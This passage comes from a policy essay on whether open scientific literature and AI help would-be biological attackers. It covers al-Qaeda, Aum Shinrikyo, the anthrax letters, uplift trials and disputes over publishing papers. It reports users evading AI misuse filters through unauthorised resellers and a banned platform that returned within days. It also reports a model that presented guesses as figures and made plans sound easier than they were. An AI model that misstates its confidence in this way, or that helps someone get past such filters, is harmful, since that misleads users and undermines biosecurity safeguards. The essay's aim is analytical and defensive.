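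On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri sent Atif a message about a book he had mostly read. He called it useful and attached a list of further reading he wanted obtained, including articles from *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. He also wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce.

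This message is the main evidence in the dispute over whether public warnings help attackers, but the warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind were probably not scientific papers. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax he said it would take to kill half the people in Washington. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead said that Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a "religious duty". The warnings may therefore have steered a group that already wanted such weapons. Redacting research papers would not have removed any of these influences.

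Al-Zawahiri did not think reading would be enough. In the same message, he called finding a specialist "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", though the group would also search on its own. Al-Qaeda then recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani state research council. As a scientist, Rauf could seek access to laboratories and conferences as well as read the literature. In a letter from Europe, he told al-Zawahiri that he had visited a high-containment laboratory and had attended, or at least obtained information about, a conference on biological agents. But he failed to get the material he wanted, and he complained about a lack of money. Al-Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dismissed him in 2000.

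His successor was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in October 2001. He later tried to restart the programme in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a microbiology institute there refused to cooperate. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

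Specialists disagree about how serious the programme was. An official US commission concluded in 2005 that it had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first estimated. Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's attempt to find out what al-Qaeda had, and his *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* includes a timeline of terrorists' efforts to get such weapons. He told the *Washington Post* that the programme was "methodical" and "professional", according to the Deccan Herald. By contrast, *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes it as a mildly serious effort that was poorly carried out and produced no results.

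Neither side thinks al-Qaeda had a finished weapon. They differ over what it might have achieved with more time, and the invasion made that impossible to know. The small budget and the change of scientist count against the more alarming view, although a plan from 1999 is weak evidence of what the group would have spent later.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had the money that Rauf lacked. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that it recruited talented young scientists and that followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and he set out to cause one after the cult won only a token number of votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections.

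Japanese investigators concentrated on the Aum Shinrikyo cult's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned its leaders in detail about the biological ones. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) filled much of the gap in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing and writing to former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. Bleek, who worked on its early stages, adds in a summary, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, that some of the interviewees were on death row.

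The researchers learned more from the interviews about what the cult did than about what it read. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, so they looked for weapons in written sources, though with poor judgement. The researchers speculate that the cult's biologists hoped to build on published laboratory work, but have no concrete evidence that the cult had what it needed to try. Bleek thinks its members almost certainly could not have succeeded.

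The biological programme failed completely. In and around Tokyo, the cult repeatedly released material it believed to be dangerous, but apparently nobody fell ill. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig said such work requires a "hands-on feel" that the cult's leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, lacked because he had trained in a different branch of microbiology. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Rosenau argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that the cult's paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere made sound scientific judgement difficult.

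The police disrupted the programme without knowing it existed. In 1990, they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. The 2011 study called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" overall, but found that their occasional interventions made the cult shelve its weapons work several times.

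Aum's chemical programme is a useful comparison because it had the same leadership, money and aims as the biological one. The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people. Danzig said that a properly trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe", which suggests that written instructions are less useful in biology. But Endo's training was a poor match for his job, so the difference between the programmes may partly reflect a bad choice of scientist as well as the difficulty of biology.

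Bleek thinks the cult would have failed even if it had solved any one of its problems, because several others would have remained. He blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. It is also unclear how much bungling, rather than difficulty, explains the failures of the much larger Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Aum was persistent, though, and returned to biological weapons after each setback.

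After his followers' repeated failures, Asahara decided that the United States was exaggerating its warnings of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. Al-Zawahiri, who had not yet tried to make biological weapons, had taken such warnings as a reason to pursue them. Bleek doubts that American officials intended any such deception, but the contrast suggests that claims that these weapons are easy to make are most persuasive to people who have never tried to make them.

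### The anthrax letters

Unlike the al-Qaeda and Aum programmes, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed people with a biological agent. They went to three media offices and two US senators, and caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. In 2008, after a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease research institute. Ivins had killed himself that July as the FBI prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

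If the FBI is right, published research probably contributed very little. Bergen describes Ivins as one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, and his job gave him access to secure laboratories. He already had the knowledge and materials that al-Qaeda had sent Rauf to find.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The FBI had relied mainly on genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and the anthrax in a flask in Ivins's care. It tested 947 samples from laboratories around the world, and only eight had all four mutations it was looking for. Seven of them reportedly came from the flask, and the eighth came from another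 laboratory that had obtained its material from the flask.

The committee agreed that this was consistent with the FBI's conclusion, but objected that the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The committee said it could not estimate how likely the link was. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), the FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not just the science. The committee had not examined the conventional detective work, and it chose not to review classified material that it learned about late in its study, so its doubts weaken the scientific case against Ivins but do not clear him.

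More important for the debate over publication, the committee also found it difficult to draw conclusions about how much skill or time the attack had required. The letters are therefore not enough to establish whether an outsider working from published sources could have done the same. If someone other than Ivins sent them, nobody knows what that person had read.

### Attempts since 2001

Later attackers have achieved little with chemical or biological weapons. Bergen notes that the Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it used crude chemical weapons and never built an effective programme. Would-be attackers in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 tried to make the poison ricin or gathered material for it, but none used it as a weapon.

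Poor sources may explain some of these failures. Pita and Gunaratna examined the manuals that jihadists shared online and found that they hardly covered biological agents and gave useless instructions for making toxins. Someone who relied on these manuals would have learned much less than the scientific literature could offer, so such failures are weak evidence about what a reader of journals could do.

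Bergen attributes the rarity of biological attacks to high technical barriers, but he also observes that terrorists prefer simple, reliable methods. Most of them can do what they want with guns or vehicles, so they never find out whether they could have made a biological weapon. The rarity of biological attacks therefore partly reflects attackers' preferences and is not a direct measure of how difficult such attacks are.

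Bergen worries that AI and synthetic biology will lower the barriers. Some terrorists already use AI to plan violence. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction.

### Anthropic's five cases

AI companies can see what people ask their models, which gives them a new kind of evidence about how people use scientific knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used the company's Claude models for biology that could also support weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence.

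Anthropic said that the people involved were working scientists and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It did not name them, their institutions or their countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. The scientists may have links to state programmes, and their work might serve medicine, weapons or both. Unlike Asahara and al-Zawahiri, they are not known attackers.

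In the first case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

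Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. Claude drew on the scientific literature to help plan the studies and interpret the data. The filters had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical.

The other three cases met less resistance. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a much stronger model draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filters allowed the request. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical goals. One of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so they mostly allowed this work.

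All these users already had scientific training, and several clearly had institutional backing. They could presumably have read the relevant papers themselves, and Claude mainly helped them work faster. The cases therefore provide evidence about AI as a research assistant for professionals, but little about what it could do for a beginner. Anthropic says they do not show that its models are making a biological attack imminent. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

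A scientist's stated purpose may not be the work's real purpose. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The warning is fair, but the same reasoning could justify suspecting almost any biologist in an unfriendly country.

Outsiders cannot check the five cases without the details that Anthropic withheld. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, called the cases "potential instances" of support for weapons development and repeated the company's caveats. They also reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. No recorded biological attack made with the help of AI supports this forecast.

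### How much the record can support

By Bleek's count, Aum's programme and the 2001 letters are the only known cases in which anyone outside a government tried to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air. Al-Qaeda never reached that stage. There have been too few failures to show that success is unlikely. If each determined group had a 30% chance of succeeding, two groups would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

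Even the known cases have large gaps. Pita and Gunaratna's account of Rauf's dismissal relies on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building complained about a foul smell after the cult sprayed material from the roof. Police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later. If an attack in the middle of Tokyo could go unrecognised for that long, other failed attempts may have gone unnoticed.

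Plans that people abandoned are even harder to find. A raid or an invasion can produce prisoners and documents, but someone who reads a few papers and gives up usually leaves no trace. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, and analysts examined his interest only because he had killed people by other means. The unknown cases could support either side of the debate. Some people may have found the information they wanted but been unable to use it, as the sceptics would expect. Others may have stopped because they could not find a crucial detail, which would support withholding such details.

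Supporters of open publication can point out that nobody has traced any of these attacks to a particular scientific paper. But al-Zawahiri asked for journal articles by name, so they cannot claim that attackers ignore the scientific literature. His reading list supports the fear, common among those who favor withholding, that a determined attacker will follow scientific references. However, he was looking for general background, not the rare findings they want to keep back. Neither al-Qaeda nor Aum put its main effort into a disease that could cause a pandemic, so their failures do not test the danger that worries these critics most.

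The record best fits the view that access to published information is not the main barrier. Al-Zawahiri wanted a specialist more than books, Aum failed despite its wealth, and the FBI attributed the only deadly attack of the three to an expert. But this also means that one skilled and willing person can remove much of the barrier, and such people may not be very rare. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 terrorists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, though engineering was the most common subject.

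Supporters of controlled access can take some encouragement from Anthropic's cases, because the filters limited the bird flu researcher to weaker models. But the banned platform quickly returned, which shows how hard such limits are to enforce. Checks on identity and affiliation would also be less effective against insiders. Rauf worked for a national research council and Ivins for the US Army, so both could have shown a repository the credentials it would ask for.

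## How far open sources take an untrained person, with and without AI

Past attacks provide little evidence of what a beginner could learn from free sources, so researchers have started testing this on volunteers. In an uplift trial, they give some beginners an AI model and compare them with others who have none, to measure the difference the AI makes (the "uplift"). The group without AI matters just as much for the debate over publication. Its members have only ordinary online sources, so their results are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how far open sources can take someone without training.

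These internet-only groups, however, can use textbooks, discussion forums and videos as well as scientific papers. None of the trials described here included a group that could search the web but not the scientific literature, so they cannot show how much the papers contributed.

### Early trials

The first trials tested planning. In 2024, RAND had teams write plans for a hypothetical biological attack, some with an AI chatbot and some with only the internet. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Answers were more accurate with GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that controlled studies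 done after the first warnings about chatbots found limited evidence that chatbots added much to what people could already do with internet access.

Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Planning is also only part of the work. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot study in which ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a practical task, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The researchers saw signs that AI helped, but ten people were too few to rule out chance.

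### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and had them do routine laboratory work for eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

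The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The internet-only group could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how. They trained them only in safety and, for four hours before the groups were assigned, in how to use AI.

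The main measure was how many people completed all the core tasks. Very few did, and AI made no visible difference.

| Share completing all core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how much both open sources and AI would help. With about 150 hours of laboratory time and access to most of the free internet, only five of 76 beginners finished.

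The result was quite different for one individual task, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, as did 68.8% of the AI group. Open sources were therefore enough to teach most people one supposedly tacit skill, but very few people managed the whole series of tasks. These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge.

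Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so scientific papers were probably not what helped most. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach technique better than reading about it. If so, restricting research papers would do little to stop beginners from learning basic skills, because instructional videos would still be available.

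AI seemed to help people get further even when they did not finish. On 21 of the 22 steps in the work, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with AI. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because they came in sequence. Someone who never starts a task misses all of its later steps, so one group can lead on nearly every step because a few more of its members started. In a statistical model that accounted for the order, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

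Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped. On the one task for which the researchers could check, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed.

The 6.6% is not an estimate of how many beginners could carry out an attack, because a real attacker's situation would differ in many ways. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy supplies or hide what they were doing, and the researchers had separated and simplified the tasks. Most participants were also university students, half of them in biological fields, so they may have learned faster than the average beginner. On the other hand, they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

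METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published one team member's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026). The team member writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the study, and that this trial covered only one danger, beginners learning laboratory work. It did not test whether AI could help a team of experts make something new.

### Why finding no difference does not prove there is none

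Four people finished with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The trial therefore gave no sign that AI helped people finish, but it did not rule out that AI helped.

With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes, compared with five in the other group, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time if AI doubled a beginner's odds of finishing, and 73% of the time if AI tripled them.

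The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The problem is worse in a pilot study. Suppose four of five people with AI succeed, but only one of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in ten, so even this large difference would not count as significant. A pilot that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

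When the Active Site researchers combined the results of all the tasks in their trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less reliable than one planned in advance, but it counts against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed. It also suggests AI probably helped a little, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

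### Bad advice in 2025

The trial did not establish why AI had helped so little. Later models might help more if the AI had given poor advice, but might not help much more if the obstacle was manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, investigated this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models. They published their reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, on 6 November 2026. They concentrated on one task that began with working out which materials and method to use, a step that required information but no manual skill. In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. Most of the group therefore seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

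The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

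Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the 31 others would have made a practical mistake even with the right approach. The 41% may also overstate how well beginners in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful.

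The 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and they handled poorly worded questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that future trials could show more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, not on how successfully beginners follow it.

The reanalysis also weakens the defense of open publication that some people base on the Active Site result. A study of an AI model that misleads its users can understate how much a better model would help them. A finding about mid-2025 AI therefore gives little assurance about what people can do with the same open sources and a newer model.

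### Tests on a computer

AI had a much larger effect when beginners worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, gave 57 people difficult biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it.

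The researchers report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but this figure compares odds. Beginners with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, more than three times the share for those without it (about 5%). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems experts had tried. On a virology problem-solving test, for example, the average scores were 5.1% for beginners without AI, 22.2% for experts and 27.7% for beginners with AI.

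With open sources alone, most participants could seldom put together a correct answer, as the 5% shows, even though they had hours to search and much of the background knowledge was presumably online.

The researchers gave participants the most relevant scientific paper for only one set of problems, and it was the only set on which AI gave no advantage. Participants averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that participants who were given the paper mainly had to read it rather than search for information. If they are right, much of AI's help to beginners comes from finding the right source, and a beginner who already has that source can make fair progress without AI.

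This is only one comparison, and several things could have distorted it. The models did not receive the paper, part of the instructions was accidentally missing, and the models sometimes refused to answer. The participants also had technical training. A stronger test would randomly assign both who receives the right paper and who uses AI.

Other results from the same study suggest that AI does more than search. When the researchers asked participants what had helped most, 35% named explanations of concepts and 25% named finding information. But corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common in answers written with AI, which led the researchers to think that correcting mistakes explained more of the improvement than explanation or search did. They used an AI model to classify the answers, so this finding needs checking by other means.

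The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them, so many participants evidently did not get the best from them. About nine in ten participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Both studies used AI from roughly the same period, so newer models cannot explain why only one found a large effect. More likely reasons are that laboratory work requires more than correct answers, and that one piece of bad advice can ruin weeks of it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that specialists overrate tacit knowledge and that models can already guide a motivated person. In the Active Site trial, beginners using mid-2025 AI seldom completed the whole job in eight weeks, but the trial did not test what a more persistent person could do.

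### AI models of late 2026 as readers of the literature

AI is improving faster than researchers can run laboratory trials. METR reports that a team of four worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. Most of the published evidence on later models therefore comes from quicker tests.

Some of these tests still involve people. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model of April 2026, people who used the model to write a laboratory plan made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Opus 4.6. None produced a complete plan. In November, the AI developer Reflection compared beginners who used its Beam model with others who used a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial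 as small and its result as not statistically significant. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure what either model added to open sources. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, expert reviewers described the model as very reliable for finding, combining and reviewing published work. They rated its helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 1 meant a basic summary of published work, like that of a specialist with a year or two of experience. The biology experts' median score was 2, which meant information specific enough to save an expert meaningful time. By this measure, the model offered trained people more than the open literature did, but less than a leading specialist would.

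Beginners may benefit less from the same model. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users tended to carry them forward. The model sometimes presented guesses as figures and made plans sound easier than they were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic still treats the model as able to meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, though it admits that this is hard to establish with confidence.

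The next model, Mythos 5.2, had a similar mix of strengths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model is "highly capable of supporting literature review" but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. It sometimes cited papers with only a superficial connection to the problem. A beginner who relied on it would get a quick, broad summary of the literature but might not notice when a paper was irrelevant.

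Tests of practical judgement show larger gaps. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI models the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it. Leading models were 26% to 46% less accurate on another test, *LABBench2* (2026), than on its earlier version, which had less realistic questions. Some of the new questions required a model to find the relevant source itself.

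Scientific papers may contribute to this gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. An AI model trained mainly on papers gets far more examples of finished results than of failures. Working scientists seem to notice the difference too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

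### Does information that is already online add any risk?

Information on the internet helps only people who can find it, recognise that it matters, understand it and use it correctly. People who defend a publication or an AI model often argue that it adds no risk because the same information is already online. This establishes only that the information exists, and the trials show why the conclusion does not follow.

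AI changes these conditions by different amounts:

- **Existence** changes least. A model mostly repeats and combines what people have already written, though it can also give advice for a particular situation that no document contains.
- **Finding** information probably changes most for a beginner. The best evidence is that AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers handed out the right paper, but that comparison had several flaws.
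- **Understanding** also becomes easier, because a model can explain technical language and answer follow-up questions. The large gains on computer-based problems probably reflect both better searching and better understanding.
- **Correct use** had changed only modestly by mid-2025, when the AI group in the laboratory got slightly further but did not finish more often. Newer models give better advice, but a person still has to carry it out.

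A made-up example shows how much this could matter even if nothing new appears online. Each percentage is the share of people reaching a stage who get past it.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The information exists | 100% | 100% |
| The person finds it | 20% | 60% |
| The person understands it | 30% | 60% |
| The person uses it correctly | 5% | 5% |
| All of the above | 0.3% | 1.8% |

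AI makes success six times as likely here without improving anyone's practical skill. The chance of success remains small with or without AI, but the difference matters more if many people try.

The Active Site trial did not find a gain close to sixfold. One reason may be that the AI often gave wrong advice, so participants understood less than they thought. Another may be that the example assumes practical skill stays the same when more people reach the last stage. The people who need AI to find and understand a source may also be the least able to put it into practice. If so, the last figure would fall as the earlier ones rose, and AI would mostly increase the number of people who get stuck in the laboratory.

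These distinctions also affect the rule that weighs benefit against expected harm, because the rule depends on c, the share of a paper's information not available elsewhere. If "available" means only that a copy exists somewhere, c is zero for anything already published. If it means that a particular reader could find and understand the information, c can be well above zero for a beginner and close to zero for an expert. A clear summary of scattered papers may therefore add risk even if every fact in it was already published.

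AI reduces this difference between readers, with mixed consequences for publication policy. Lewis and colleagues suggested writing up risky results in specialist language, but this gives less protection if a model can translate it for anyone. The extra citations that worried Esvelt matter less if AI can find hazardous material without them. Withholding a detail achieves little if a model can reconstruct it from other papers. If the detail is truly missing, withholding it could achieve more than before, because AI makes the rest of the literature easier to use.

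How much any of this raises the danger of an attack is still a matter of judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what they would conclude if someone repeated the laboratory trial and found that AI made beginners five times as successful. The forecasters thought such a result would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, which also depends on things other than beginners' laboratory skill.

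## What happened when papers were contested

Since 2001, scientists and officials have tried several times to keep all or part of a biological paper out of print, but they have rarely succeeded. In 2012, journals nearly removed some details from the two H5N1 bird flu papers, but they published both in full. In the one well-known case of redaction, in 2013, a journal left out the genetic sequence of a newly reported botulinum toxin.

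### Mousepox and the editors' statement

The *Journal of Virology* published the mousepox paper in February 2001, months before the anthrax letters. Australian researchers working on pest control had produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and critics feared the paper could help someone do the same with smallpox. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government had decided publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise accidentally create the same danger with a contagious virus. Some experts thought the paper also helped defense against smallpox, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop the disease and prompted work on drugs. Others thought no journal should have printed it.

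The scientists and editors had little basis for judging the risk. As *One Study, Two Paths* points out, none of them had access to classified information about who might possess smallpox.

The anthrax letters made the question more urgent, and some American politicians began asking whether journals were helping terrorists. The American Society for Microbiology urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring the two sides together. Scientists, publishers and security experts met in Washington on 9 January 2003, and a smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day. The group published the resulting joint statement, with an introduction, as *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). *Science* carried it on 21 February 2003, although the National Academies' 2017 review dates it to 2004 in the main text.

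The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, and Ariella Rosengard, whose 2002 paper on smallpox had drawn criticism. In their introduction, they reported a view "shared by nearly all" that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", although nobody could define such information. They agreed that a journal should change or reject a paper if an editor thought its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

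They also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to repeat the work. An editor who removes dangerous details to keep the first promise will often break the second, and the statement offered no way to choose between them. Hagmann reported in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that some people also saw the statement as a pre-emptive strike against heavy-handed government rules.

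### The 2004 report and the NSABB's first cases

The National Research Council's Fink committee wanted review to start much earlier. Its 2004 report recommended that existing university safety committees examine seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out. For publication, it preferred voluntary action by scientists to government regulation. It also argued that any system for reviewing papers would have to be acceptable to journals outside the United States.

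The government created an expert board, the NSABB, as the committee had advised, but was slow to set up the early reviews. The board proposed a system for them in 2007 and, Rappert notes, was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. Meanwhile, agencies sent the board finished manuscripts.

The first two of these manuscripts arrived in September 2005. Both concerned the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 40 to 50 million people. One analysed some of the virus's genes, and the other described a reconstruction of the virus. *Science*, which had the second paper, had already urged the scientists to consult federal health agencies. The office of the US health secretary then raised its own concerns and asked for the board's opinion. The board recommended publishing both papers, with added text about the benefits for public health.

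*Science* published its paper on 7 October with an editorial but without the changes to the text, according to the National Academies. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, wrote that officials could advise but could not stop a paper just because they considered it "sensitive". If a paper was too dangerous to publish, he argued, the government should classify it. Kennedy also wanted the board to develop general principles and stop judging individual papers.

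The same year, the health department tried to stop a *PNAS* paper that mathematically modeled a botulinum attack on the milk supply. The researchers wanted to show how to protect the supply, but officials feared that the paper would guide an attacker. By the time their letter arrived, the journal had accepted the paper and given reporters an advance copy. The journal delayed publication while its representatives met the officials. The governing council of the National Academy of Sciences then decided to publish the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

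### The request to redact the H5N1 papers

The H5N1 dispute began with two research groups funded by the US government, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each had produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Natural H5N1 seldom passes from person to person, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild cases may never see a doctor.

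Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the NSABB examined the papers. According to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report, NIH did not know that the results raised security concerns until the groups submitted their manuscripts, though it had paid for the work.

All 23 members of the NSABB voted to recommend that the journals redact the mutations and the experimental details. They also wanted more explanation of the research's purpose and safety measures. Resnik (2024) recalls in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* that the board's main concern was deliberate misuse, and that the risk of an accident in another laboratory was secondary.

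On 20 December 2011, the government passed the request to *Science* and *Nature*. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called this unprecedented. The government could not enforce the request, but both journals and both groups of scientists agreed to cooperate. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them.

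### The search for a way to share the details

The board had recommended redaction on the understanding that scientists with a good reason to see the details would still get them. Officials said they would try to build a secure system to share them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it, but the pause lasted a year.

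The system raised questions nobody had settled in advance. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, asked who would make sure approved readers did not share the details.

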